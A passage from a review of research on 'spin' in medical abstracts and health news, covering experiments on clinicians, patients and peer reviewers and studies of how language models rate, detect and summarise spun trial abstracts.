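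Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, reanalyzed the same responses to see which physicians had judged the overstated conclusions correctly. They counted a validity rating below 5 as correct for an overstated conclusion and a rating of 5 or more as correct for a neutral one. Physicians who had led clinical research were correct more often than the others on overstated conclusions (67% compared with 49%) but less often on neutral ones (50% compared with 60%).

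Much of the researchers' apparent skill therefore came from judging all conclusions more harshly. A reader who distrusts everything will reject every overstated conclusion, but also every sound one. A better measure of discernment is how much more often a group accepted neutral conclusions than overstated ones. This gap was 17 percentage points for physicians with research experience and 9 for those without, but the groups were small enough that the difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance.

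*Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?* (Khanpara and Prakash, 2021) describes a trial in which physiotherapists read a single abstract with or without spin. Most who read the spun original did not spot the spin, and they were moderately more confident in the treatment. Because the trial used only one abstract, this difference may reflect peculiarities of that text rather than a general effect of spin.

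Van Hoesel and Bakker (2026), in *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts*, tested clinicians and clinical researchers on abstracts in clinical psychology. The 95% confidence interval for spin's effect on perceived effectiveness ran from −0.01 to 1.07, which is compatible with no effect and with one as large as SPIIN's. The Bayes factor was 1.8, meaning that the data were less than twice as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. They concluded that they had no convincing evidence for or against an effect. Yet van Hoesel (2025), in *A Brief Overview of Spin*, lists an earlier version of the study among those that "find no such effect", which treats a nonsignificant result as a null one.

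### Spin on either side of the significance threshold

All these experiments used trials that had missed at least one primary outcome. Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*, tested whether spin also matters when the result is significant. They invented a trial of two drugs for chronic low back pain, Naranex and Bulofil, and wrote four abstracts of it. In all four, Naranex reduced disability by 1.31 points more than Bulofil on a scale from 0 to 24. Two abstracts gave a p-value of 0.06 and a confidence interval from −0.08 to 2.70, and the other two gave a p-value of 0.04 and an interval from 0.08 to 2.54. One abstract in each pair had spin. This 2×2 factorial design can show whether the effect of spin depends on statistical significance, and it could be used to test AI evaluators in the same way.

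The abstract was heavily spun. The title said that Naranex "improved patient's condition", and the results stressed a subgroup of women and another of patients who took their medication as directed. The abstract described improvements as "much better" and "particularly large". It also described side effects as less common with Naranex, although 5 of 63 patients on Naranex had them, compared with 6 of 57 on Bulofil (p = 0.89). The conclusion suggested that the drug might work for other types of chronic pain.

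Jankowski and colleagues randomised 404 people in France and the UK and analysed the 297 who completed the questionnaire, 81% of whom were students in health subjects. Readers rated their agreement with "Naranex is better than Bulofil" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). When the p-value was 0.06, the median rating was 1 for the neutral abstract and 6 for the spun one. When the p-value was 0.04, the median rating was 7 for both.

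The last comparison is weak evidence about whether spin matters in successful trials. The median rating for the neutral abstract was already at the top of the scale, so spin had almost no room to raise it. Jankowski and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling effect. Asking readers to rate the size of the benefit, or their willingness to prescribe the drug, might have shown a difference.

With the neutral abstracts, the median answer moved from one end of the scale to the other when the p-value changed from 0.06 to 0.04, even though the estimated benefit was identical and the two p-values are nearly the same evidence. When the result was nonsignificant, at least three quarters of readers gave the lowest possible answer, although almost the entire confidence interval favoured Naranex. A careful reader would have answered near the middle of the scale or somewhat above it. Spin therefore moved readers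 from too much doubt to too much confidence, and only part of the five-point jump took them away from the truth.

The wording of the neutral abstracts probably contributed. The abstract with a p-value of 0.06 repeatedly stated that there was no statistically significant difference, while the one with a p-value of 0.04 concluded that Naranex was "significantly better than Bulofil", which is close to the statement readers then had to judge. The experiment thus compares two conventional ways of describing a result as well as two p-values. An abstract that gave only the estimate and its interval, without the word "significant", would help separate the effect of the wording from that of the p-value.

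### Spun health news

The largest spin effects come from news stories. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, recruited 900 members of Inspire, a large online community for patients and caregivers. Each person read one story about a drug study, either as published with the names removed or in a rewritten version. Each trial covered a different kind of research and used ten stories and 300 readers. Readers then rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, again from 0 to 10.

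| Research behind the story | Spun | Neutral | Spin effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trials in patients, without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

Spun stories about animal and laboratory studies scored slightly higher than spun stories about randomised trials in patients. The comparison is rough because the stories and drugs differed, but these readers seem to have given little weight to how far a treatment was from being proven in patients.

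The neutral versions differed from the originals in more than spin. The researchers rewrote every headline, removed or altered interviews in most of the stories, and added cautions to all of them. For animal and laboratory research, the standard caution was that fewer than 1% of drugs tested at that stage are approved for use in patients. A reader should rate a drug lower after learning this, so the measured effect combines the influence of spin with that of a warning the original stories lacked. Even with this warning, readers of the neutral stories about laboratory research gave a mean rating of 5.8.

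### Why the effects differ in size

The spin effect was about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations in the news trials, 0.24 in SPIIN and −0.03 among the Japanese physicians. Boutron and Haneef's team suggest three reasons why spin had more influence in news stories than in abstracts: patients have less experience interpreting research, news stories contain more spin, and abstracts give the design, sample size and estimated effect, which readers can check against the claims.

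Differences in research experience do not readily explain why the two experiments had different results. The SPIIN readers were experienced researchers, yet spin raised their ratings. Only about a third of the Japanese physicians had led a study, and their ratings did not rise. The two estimates differ by 0.78 points, about twice the standard error of the difference, so chance alone could explain the gap, though this is unlikely. If the difference is real, the texts probably account for more of it than the readers do. Every abstract in the Japanese experiment stated the primary results, whereas some spun abstracts in SPIIN omitted or obscured them. Specialty, country and the strength of the claims also differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause.

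The choice of texts also affects the size of the effect. When several outlets had covered the same study, the researchers studying news stories picked the story with the most spin. SPIIN used only abstracts that reported failed trials and had spin in the conclusion. These choices make an effect easier to detect, but the averages do not apply to the abstracts or news stories readers ordinarily see.

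### What bundled spin hides

Except for the trial by Shinohara and colleagues, these experiments mostly changed several things at once. A difference in ratings therefore shows that the changes together had an effect, but not whether the title, the omitted outcomes, the subgroups or the adjectives produced it. Jankowski and colleagues say they cannot tell whether one type of spin was enough to have an effect or whether all of them were needed.

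Some types of spin may also put readers off while others persuade them. An overstated conclusion made Japanese physicians trust the conclusion less, and poor reporting may have made the SPIIN trials look less rigorous. If so, a modest overall effect could hide a strong effect of one type.

Bundling also mixes the effect of wording with the effect of information. The spun abstracts about Naranex contained subgroup results that the neutral ones lacked, including a difference of 2.4 points for patients who took their medication (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 4.54). Such results are weak evidence, but a reader who raised a rating slightly because of them was responding to evidence as well as wording. The rewriting in SPIIN also added or removed secondary outcomes. To measure the influence of wording alone, researchers would have to keep the reported results identical in both versions.

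Measuring the effect of each type of spin separately would take far more readers. Suppose three types each contributed a third of the SPIIN effect, or 0.08 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 2,450 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one type, compared with SPIIN's 150. A factorial design could test all three types on the same readers, using eight versions of each abstract, but it would still need close to 5,000 readers in total.

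### Ratings and treatment decisions

A doctor who rates a drug higher may still not prescribe it. Prescribing is a yes-or-no choice, so a shift of 0.7 points matters only for doctors who are already close to changing their minds. Doctors also weigh side effects, cost, guidelines, other trials and the patient's wishes. The experiments removed most of this context and often the drug's name, so readers could not use what they already knew.

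SPIIN's main question is also ambiguous. A treatment can be "beneficial to patients" without being better than its comparator, if the comparator is effective too. A clinician who concluded that two cancer drugs worked about equally well could reasonably give the new one a high score. The question about Naranex avoids this ambiguity by naming the comparator.

Evidence about real decisions is scarce. Chiu and colleagues found one relevant investigation, which compared published articles on antidepressants for anxiety with the FDA's reviews of the same trials. Three of the 16 trials had nonpositive results and articles that contained spin, and the FDA had judged all three questionable or negative. The articles were more favorable than the FDA's assessment, but the comparison doesn't show that they changed anyone's treatment. *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical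 Literature*, by Millar and Budgell, cites research in which grant proposals with more promotional language were more likely to win funding. The link may not be causal, since applicants with stronger projects may also write more confidently.

News coverage offers some suggestive cases. Boutron and Haneef's team describe how patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, quickly began taking lithium after an animal study and a small early trial. Later research found that lithium did not work. These patients had few alternatives and might have tried it even after a report without spin, so the case cannot show how much spin contributed.

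The experiments could also overstate the lasting effect of spin on belief. Readers gave their ratings immediately after reading a single text and could not look further. In SPIIN, spin increased interest in the full article by 0.77 points (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.47), so outside an experiment some of the readers it misled might read the full results and revise their opinion.

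## What peer reviewers and editors catch and miss

Nearly all the abstracts in the audits had passed peer review, so review leaves a lot of spin in place. To learn how much it removes, researchers need the original manuscript and the reviewers' comments, which most journals keep private. The BioMed Central (BMC) medical journals publish both, so much of the evidence comes from them.

### Comments on the text and on the abstract

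Lazarus and colleagues, who had audited non-randomised studies from BMC journals, compared 128 such articles in 2016 with the submitted manuscripts and the reviewers' reports. Reviewers had pointed out at least one example of spin in 70 manuscripts (55%). They identified 123 examples, and the authors completely deleted 82 of them (67%). But for 97 of the 128 articles (76%), reviewers missed spin in the abstract's conclusion.

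The 76% is a share of all 128 reports, including any whose conclusions had no spin, so the miss rate among reports with a spun conclusion must have been at least 76%. But the team's standard was strict, and a reviewer who let a causal word such as "improve" stand may have thought it acceptable.

*Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison for 93 trials in BMC journals. Reviewers asked for changes to the conclusions of 30 manuscripts. The authors toned down 27 to match the results and inflated the other three. They changed the conclusion in only 15 abstracts, so at least 15 articles had a new conclusion in the main text and the old one in the abstract. Some of those abstracts may already have been accurate. Still, both comparisons suggest that reviewers often notice an overstatement in the body of a paper and leave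 the abstract's conclusion as it was.

Reviewers also rarely catch outcome switching. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) tested a checklist tool against ordinary review on 119 trial manuscripts. Experts in systematic reviews compared each manuscript's primary outcome with the trial's registration, counting changes in how or when the outcome was measured as switches. The journals' own reviewers noticed 11% of the switches (95% confidence interval 3% to 26%). They wrongly reported a switch in only 2% of the other manuscripts, so a complaint about a switched outcome is probably right. A reviewer's silence is very weak evidence against a switch, because it only multiplies the odds of one by 0.89/0.98, or about 0.91.

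### Limitations in the discussion section

Reviewers have more influence on the discussion section. *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* (Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet, 2019) used software to compare the discussion sections of 446 trial manuscripts with the published versions. The mean number of sentences acknowledging a limitation rose from 2.48 to 3.87. Of the 202 manuscripts that acknowledged no limitations, 63 acknowledged at least one when published. A third of the published reports still acknowledged no limitations.

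Hedging hardly changed. Words such as "may" and "suggest" made up 2.06% of the discussion in manuscripts and 2.13% in published articles, a difference of less than one word in a discussion of 1,000 words. Added and removed hedges may have cancelled out in the average. Keserlioglu and colleagues read two papers closely and found that reviewers had asked authors to soften some claims and make others less speculative. The software also counted hedges in every sentence, so a correction to the most important claim would barely change the percentage.

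A doctor who reads only the abstract sees few of these added limitations. Parisien (2026), in *Epistemic Asymmetry Between Abstracts and Discussion Sections in the Orthopaedic Literature*, examined 201 orthopaedic articles and found that the abstracts contained much less hedging than the discussions, by 1.15 standard deviations, and that 94% of the abstracts included no limitations. Abstracts have little room for caveats, so some gap is unavoidable.

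### Requests that make a report worse

In the 2016 comparison, reviewers asked for additional spin in 19 of the 128 manuscripts (15%), and authors added it in 11 of those.

Reviewers can also contribute to spin by requesting extra analyses. In Hopewell and colleagues' sample, reviewers did this for 20 manuscripts. Fifteen teams added unplanned subgroup or sensitivity analyses (which test whether a result survives different assumptions) without identifying them as unplanned in their articles. Only one team refused such a request. A reviewer may have a good reason to ask whether a result holds in older patients, but a reader who mistakes the added analysis for a planned one will give it too much weight.

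Editors sometimes push authors toward more negative conclusions. CRTonline's *no spin zone not in cardiology* quotes a journal editor, Fihn, who said that he and his colleagues had several times asked authors to change conclusions from weakly positive to "categorically negative". That change is right if the trial ruled out a worthwhile benefit. If the trial was inconclusive, an audit of spin would record the change as an improvement even though it replaced one error with another. Hemming and colleagues often found this second error, an unsupported claim of no difference.

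### A funder that reviews for spin

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American research funder, publishes a final report on every project it pays for. Each report must cover all the planned outcomes and can run to 15,000 words. PCORI's reviewers and editors can ask for revisions but cannot reject a report, and they specifically look for spin.

Two raters read the feedback on 64 of these reports and found comments about spin in 55 (86%). Selective reporting was the most common complaint (46 reports), followed by inappropriate interpretation (40). The authors revised their text to address every comment in 38 reports, defended their wording in 9, and did neither in 8. Nobody independently checked how much spin the reports contained, so the 86% is not a detection rate. The research team also included the director of PCORI's review programme and two of its other editors.

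Even here, an abstract could go uncorrected. One reviewer suggested that the abstract mention that doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment might explain the result. The authors added this limitation to the discussion instead, and the raters counted the comment as addressed.

The corrections don't seem to have carried over to journals. The researchers found 44 journal articles on parts of the projects that had drawn comments, and 27 (61%) contained the same spin as the original report. That spin appeared in 12 of the 19 articles accepted before the authors received PCORI's feedback and 14 of the 24 accepted afterwards. These samples are too small to show whether the feedback reduced spin, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 34 percentage points lower after the feedback to 24 points higher.

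### How often conclusions change

Larger journals with more editorial staff may do better than the BMC journals. *Changes to Research Article Abstracts Between Submission and Publication* (Kotanidis, Gorey and colleagues, 2025) compared the abstracts of articles submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022 with the versions later published there or in another journal. For trials, masked assessors judged whether the design, primary outcome, adverse events and conclusion had become better or worse. HealthDay (2025) reports that 59% of the 496 trial abstracts improved. The conclusion changed most often, in 44.2% of abstracts.

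The improvement was more common in the five general medical journals with the highest impact factors (a measure of how often other articles cite a journal), at 72.1% compared with 48.3% elsewhere. For conclusions, the figures were 48% and 27%. All the researchers were editors or editorial fellows at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published most of the trials in the high-impact group. Masking reduces the risk that they favoured their own journal's work. But the assessors looked for any substantive improvement, so a better conclusion may only contain a result that the first version lacked.

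These figures seem to contradict *Differences Between Manuscript Versions* (Malički, Jerončić and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 67 comparisons of this type and concluded that primary conclusions rarely change. Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a change. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared 119 journal articles with their preprints, the versions posted online before review. It counted a conclusion as changed only if one version claimed a notable benefit and the other did not. This happened in two trials. One went from positive to negative after its authors found errors in their analysis, and the other went from negative to positive after a change of statistical method. Replacing "much better" with "slightly better" would remove spin but would not count as a change on this measure.

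*Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* found that the abstract's conclusion changed between versions in 33 of 139 studies.

*An Analysis of the History, Content, and Spin of Abstracts* (Spungen, Burton and colleagues, 2022) compared spin in the preprint and journal abstracts of 161 COVID-19 trials, using assessors who did not know which version was which. The journal version had less spin in 25% of pairs and more in 8%. There was no difference in 66%, but those pairs include abstracts that had no spin to remove. Bero and colleagues, cited in *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*, found only marginal changes in spin across 67 pairs.

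| Comparison | Pairs or studies | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopewell and colleagues | 93 | Abstract's conclusion altered | 16% |
| Kotanidis and colleagues | 496 | Substantive change to abstract's conclusion | 44% |
| *Changes in evidence* | 139 | Abstract's conclusion changed | 24% |
| Bai and colleagues | 119 | Claim of benefit appeared or disappeared | 2% |
| Spungen and colleagues | 161 | Less spin in journal abstract | 25% |
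| Spungen and colleagues | 161 | More spin in journal abstract | 8% |

### What before-and-after comparisons cannot show

Comparing two versions shows that a text changed, but not why. Authors revise on their own, respond to co-authors, correct mistakes and cut words to fit another journal's format. Of the 139 studies in *Changes in evidence*, 91 had more than one preprint version, so some of the changes may have come before any journal was involved. At the BMC journals, researchers can match changes to reviewers' requests, but comments from outside academic editors are usually unpublished. To measure the effect of review, researchers would need to follow similar manuscripts over the same period without review.

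These comparisons also leave out manuscripts that never appeared in a journal. Spungen and colleagues found more spin in the 75 preprints that remained unpublished than in those that journals later published. If journals rejected them because of the spin, review does more good than the matched pairs suggest. But there are other explanations for the difference. The unpublished abstracts were also less complete, Bai and colleagues found that small trials and those with a high risk of bias were less likely to reach a journal, and some authors may never have submitted their work.

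Peer review may also affect the first draft. Authors who expect a sceptical reviewer may tone down their claims before submitting, and others may exaggerate to get a reviewer's attention. Both effects are already in the "before" version, so the comparison doesn't measure them. Results from BMC journals may not apply elsewhere, since reviewers whose reports are public might be gentler than anonymous ones.

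### Reviewers and positive results

A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. Emerson, Warme and colleagues wrote two manuscripts about an invented trial and had reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assess one or the other. Science News' *Journal bias* describes the design. All the patients supposedly received an antibiotic before joint replacement or spine surgery, and half continued it for 24 hours afterwards. One manuscript reported that one of the regimens worked better, while the other reported no clear difference. The texts were otherwise the same, including five deliberate errors. Reviewers knew they might receive a test manuscript during the year, but not that this was it.

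Of 238 reviewers, 210 returned a report. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, lists three ways in which they favoured the positive version:

| | Positive result | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recommending publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Mean number of planted errors found | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Mean score for the methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |

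Surgeons were debating which regimen to use and would have found either result useful, so the difference in recommendations is hard to justify. The difference may also vary between journals. In early results, it was 27 percentage points at one journal and 7 at the other, where it was not statistically significant.

A more charitable explanation for the difference in errors found is that reviewers may have expected the longer course to help, which would have given them reason to search a null result for mistakes. Either way, errors in positive papers are more likely to survive review. Reviewers missed most of the errors in both versions, which is not unusual. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites a study in which 607 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors.

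Emerson and colleagues varied the result rather than the wording, so their experiment did not test spin. If reviewers are less critical when a trial appears to have succeeded, presenting a failed trial as a success might lead to an easier review, but this is conjecture.

Enthusiastic wording alone may not help authors. In another experiment, 125 surgeons with reviewing experience each rated ten abstracts, which researchers had rewritten in technical, scientific, promotional and dispassionate styles. The promotional versions did worst, though style accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in recommendations. Reviewers may be more alert to phrases like "excellent results" than to an abstract that reports a favourable secondary outcome in neutral language and leaves out the primary one.

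## Experiments that give spun abstracts to language models

Yun and colleagues repeated SPIIN with language models in place of clinicians. They gave the 30 pairs of cancer abstracts to 22 models and asked how likely treatment A was to benefit patients, on the same 0–10 scale. Spin raised the models' ratings by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians. Many of the models could recognise spin when asked about it directly, but it still raised their ratings.

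### The texts and the models

According to SPIIN's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact of "Spin" on the Interpretation of Results of Randomized Trials*, one researcher rewrote each abstract following written guidelines and a second checked the rewrite. Each rewrite had to stay within 25 words of the original length. The researchers deleted titles, authors and journal names and gave the treatments generic names. In 10 of the 30 spun abstracts, the conclusion did not acknowledge the nonsignificant primary outcome. The other 20 had a lower level of spin.

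Seven of the 22 models were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eight were general models that anyone can download, such as Llama 3, and seven were downloadable models that their developers had trained further on medical material. All date from 2023 or 2024. Each model rated all 60 texts one at a time, whereas each clinician had read only one. The models were instructed to give a number without any explanation, so they could not work through the results in writing before answering.

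For each model, Yun and colleagues fitted the regression

rating = a + b × s,

where s is 1 for a spun version and 0 for a neutral one. The fitted value of a is the mean rating of the neutral versions, and b is the spin effect.

The spin effect was above the clinicians' 0.71 for all 22 models, ranging from 1.24 for BioMedGPT to 6.05 for AlpaCare, both medical models. For every model except BioMedGPT, it was above 1.35, the upper end of the clinicians' confidence interval. Medical training gave no clear protection, as the average effect was 3.4 for the medical models, 3.1 for the commercial ones and 3.6 for the rest. Larger models were not reliably less affected either. Spin raised the ratings of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by 4.40 points and those of the 8-billion version by 2.20, but in the older Llama 2 family the largest model was the least affected.

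A model can have a small spin effect and still be a poor evaluator. One that answered 5 to every abstract would have a spin effect of zero and be useless. BioMedGPT may be close to this, because its spin effect became exactly 0.00 when the prompt labeled the abstract as containing spin or not, even when the label was wrong.

### The comparison with clinicians

Even a perfectly careful reader could show a spin effect on these pairs, because the two versions often report different facts. One pair describes a trial of colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, with or without an added intervention A. In the passages that Yun and colleagues print, the spun version reports that among women with mildly abnormal test results, doctors found precancerous changes in 14.4% with intervention A and 11.4% without it (p = 0.035, one-sided). The neutral version gives the result for all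 the women, 21.8% compared with 19.9% (p = 0.143), and concludes that the addition "was not more effective". GPT-4o Mini rated the spun version 7 and the neutral one 3.

Some of that four-point difference is reasonable, since the spun passages report a gain of three percentage points and the neutral ones report a gain of two. But the spun passages also contain reasons for doubt. The gain is in a subgroup, and its p-value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the hoped-for direction. The usual two-sided p-value would be about 0.07.

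The neutral conclusions also lower ratings. A model that takes "not more effective" literally will give a low rating even if the result was only inconclusive, as in the breast cancer trial.

But the clinicians read the same texts, so the missing facts and blunt conclusions can explain why the models' spin effect was above zero but not, by themselves, why it was nearly five times the clinicians'. The clinicians may have been better at discounting spin. They knew the field, and an experienced trialist who sees a subgroup result and no primary outcome will suspect that the trial failed. Or they may have responded weakly to abstracts in general. SPIIN included no successful trials, so nobody knows how high the same clinicians would have rated a treatment that clearly worked. If they would have given it only 5, spin moved them about a third of the way there from their mean neutral rating of 2.9.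 A fairer comparison would divide the spin effect by the rise in ratings that a real benefit produces, for both models and clinicians.

There is some evidence that models overreact to results even when nobody has spun them. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models a series of measurements from biological experiments, without commentary, and asked after each one how probable a related hypothesis was. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the probabilities they stated were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time, and models tended to change their estimates by more than the evidence justified. This general overreaction may account for part of the 3.38 points.

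The comparison also depends on the readers and the texts. Spin affected the patients who read health news and the readers of the nonsignificant Naranex abstracts much more than it affected the clinicians in SPIIN. Yun and colleagues showed that these models were more susceptible to spin in these abstracts than experienced cancer researchers were, but not that the models are more susceptible than people in general.

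Even so, the gap of 2.67 points is too large to dismiss. The most likely explanation is that the models took the authors' account largely at face value, both when it was spun and when it was too negative.

### Detecting spin without discounting it

In a separate prompt, Yun and colleagues defined spin and asked the models whether each abstract contained it. The models were right 67% of the time on average, and the best was right 97% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a few models scored that because they gave every abstract the same label.

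A more detailed prompt may help. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its categories. The model scored each of the 60 SPIIN abstracts four times and was right in 230 of 240 cases. It caught all the spun versions and wrongly flagged about 8% of the neutral ones.

Perlis then used the model to check 663 abstracts of trials and meta-analyses from three leading psychiatry journals and found possible or probable spin in 44.6%. If the model wrongly flagged 8% of the abstracts without spin here too, the true figure would be nearer 40%. It could be lower still, because the SPIIN pairs include fewer borderline cases than ordinary abstracts, so the model may wrongly flag a larger share of them.

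Six of the models that Yun and colleagues tested detected spin with more than 80% accuracy. Even so, spin generally raised these models' ratings of the treatment's benefit by more than it had raised the clinicians' ratings.

The likely reason is that the rating prompt never mentioned spin. A language model can have an ability that it doesn't use on a particular prompt, especially if it must answer with a single number. In a related result, *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that the strength of the evidence for a medical claim can be recovered from the numbers a model computes internally as it processes the claim, but not from the grade it gives when asked. An AI evaluator that scores high on a spin-detection test may therefore still give unsound ratings.

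### Telling the model about spin

Yun and colleagues tried to close this gap with three prompts, each of which included a definition of spin and advice to treat abstracts containing it with more scepticism. The first also included a correct label for whether the abstract contained spin. The second included the model's own earlier label, whether or not it was correct. With the third, the model had to label the abstract itself and then rate the treatment in the same answer.

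The table gives the spin effect on rated benefit for all 22 models and for a selection of them.

| Model | Original prompt | Correct label | Own label | Detect, then rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 22 | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.90 | 2.93 | 3.80 | 2.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
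| Llama 3 70B | 4.40 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.10 |
| Med42 70B (medical) | 4.83 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
| AlpaCare 7B (medical) | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | −1.29 |

Correct labels removed less than half of the spin effect. Some of the remaining effect may be justified because the two versions contain different facts, but Llama 3 70B barely changed its ratings even when the prompt identified which abstracts to distrust.

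The models' own labels helped less because they were often wrong, and marking a spun abstract as neutral or a neutral one as spun does harm. If each label shifts ratings by the same amount whatever the abstract, then with equal numbers of spun and neutral texts, labels of accuracy p should achieve 2p − 1 times the reduction from perfect labels. For an accuracy of 0.67, that is about a third of 1.44 points, or 0.5. The actual reduction was 0.79, more than this rough calculation predicts.

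It is harder to explain why detecting and then rating worked best. The model still relied on its own judgement about spin, yet the spin effect was smaller than with correct labels in 17 of the 22 models. Models may detect spin more accurately when they answer both questions together. This would fit GPT-4o Mini's ratings of the spun colposcopy abstract, which were 7 with the original prompt, 6 with the correct label, 7 with the model's own label and 4 when it detected and then rated. The two label prompts differ only in whether they say that the abstract contains spin. Since the ratings differed, the model had probably missed the spin when asked about it separately, and the 4 suggests that it noticed the spin in the combined prompt. A model may also give more weight to a verdict it has just written than to one supplied in the prompt.

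A less encouraging explanation is that the models became harsher about everything. The spin effect is a difference between two averages, so it also shrinks when ratings bunch together near zero. GPT-4o Mini's rating of the neutral colposcopy abstract also fell, from 3 to 2. The Japanese physicians with research experience had the same problem. AlpaCare ended up rating the neutral versions 1.29 points higher than the spun ones, which suggests that it was penalising the label instead of reading the results more carefully.

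Adding abstracts that draw accurate conclusions from successful trials would separate the two explanations. If the combined prompt also lowered the model's ratings of those treatments, it would be lowering ratings generally without helping the model distinguish spun abstracts from accurate ones.

Newer work on AI evaluators supports the general approach of having a model check itself. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a model judged answers, criticised its own judgement for one bias and then judged again. This raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 26B from 0.764 to 0.916 on a test of bias towards wordy answers. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, had less to gain because it already scored above 0.95 on three of the seven biases with an ordinary prompt. But the prompt for each critique named the bias to look for. Spin has dozens of forms, and in ordinary use an evaluator is not told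 in advance which of them, if any, an abstract contains.

### A second set of abstracts

Thirty cancer trials are a narrow basis for conclusions about medicine, so Yun and colleagues added 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. Earlier auditors had found spin in all 150. GPT-4o wrote a neutral version of each, using the instructions SPIIN's researchers had followed, and the team corrected only the formatting. No clinicians rated these pairs.

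| | 30 SPIIN pairs | 150 further pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy in detecting spin | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Spin effect, original prompt | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Spin effect, correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Spin effect, own label | 2.59 | 2.00 |

Spin again raised the ratings most models gave, but by much less. Yun and colleagues think this is probably because a model, GPT-4o, wrote the neutral versions. It may have left some of the spin in, which would make the two versions more alike and spin harder to detect.

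GPT-4o's rewriting may also have changed fewer facts than SPIIN's. SPIIN's neutral versions contain results that the original abstracts left out, such as the deaths in the breast cancer trial, which must have come from the full articles. GPT-4o worked from the abstract, so it could supply a missing primary outcome only by remembering the trial or making the number up. If it did change fewer facts, the 1.99 points reflect wording and emphasis more than the 3.38 do, and the missing facts explain part of the difference between the two figures. But the trials came from other specialties, which could also explain some of the difference.

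The models' own labels didn't help at all with these abstracts. This is not surprising, because at an accuracy of 0.60 the rough calculation above predicts a reduction of only 0.2 points. Detecting and then rating reduced the spin effect somewhat, but less than correct labels did, whereas with the SPIIN pairs it reduced the effect more. An evaluator reading a new abstract has no correct label, so detecting and then rating is the best method available to it, but that method's benefit also shrank the most on less carefully prepared texts.

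### Spin in plain-language summaries

People often use models to explain research rather than score it. Yun and colleagues asked each model to summarise the abstracts in words a fifth grader (about ten years old) could understand. Three models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. They rated benefit higher from summaries of spun abstracts than from summaries of neutral ones. For the 150 further pairs, the difference was 0.80 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.69 for GPT-4o Mini and 1.70 for OpenBioLLM 70B. The differences were considerably larger for the SPIIN pairs.

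A small version of Gemini 1.5 summarised the spun abstract of a leukaemia trial. The summary correctly reported that survival was about the same in both groups, but added that "using Treatment A itself was a good thing for survival" and stressed that girls had done better than boys. Its summary of the neutral version said that Treatment A was no better than the regular medicine.

A faithful summary of a spun abstract will contain spin, so these results show that the models did not correct the spin, but not whether they made it worse. Yun and colleagues leave that question open. No patients or other lay readers rated the summaries, so the figures depend on evaluators that were themselves susceptible to spin.

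Models can also add claims when the source is not a spun abstract. For *Faithful by Design* (2026), an annotator compared 51 model-written summaries with the trial records they were based on, scoring each from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The mean score for unsupported claims was 1.55, as the summaries regularly contained statements the annotator could not trace to the record. Selective reporting was a smaller problem, with a mean of 2.71. Some summaries made results look more favourable than the record did, but a score that close to 3, from a single annotator, is weak evidence of a general tendency to do so.

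### Comparing a conclusion with its abstract

Researchers can also use a model's tendency to accept authors' claims to detect spin. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, reasoned that if a model classifies a trial as a success from the conclusion alone but as a failure from the whole abstract, the conclusion is probably misleading.

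One study tested three OpenAI models on 250 cancer trials from seven leading journals, each with two arms and one primary outcome. Two researchers determined that 146 of the trials had met that outcome and 104 had not. The models then classified the trials from the conclusion alone and from progressively more of the abstract. The best model, o1, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, was right 92% of the time with the conclusion alone and 97% with the title and full abstract.

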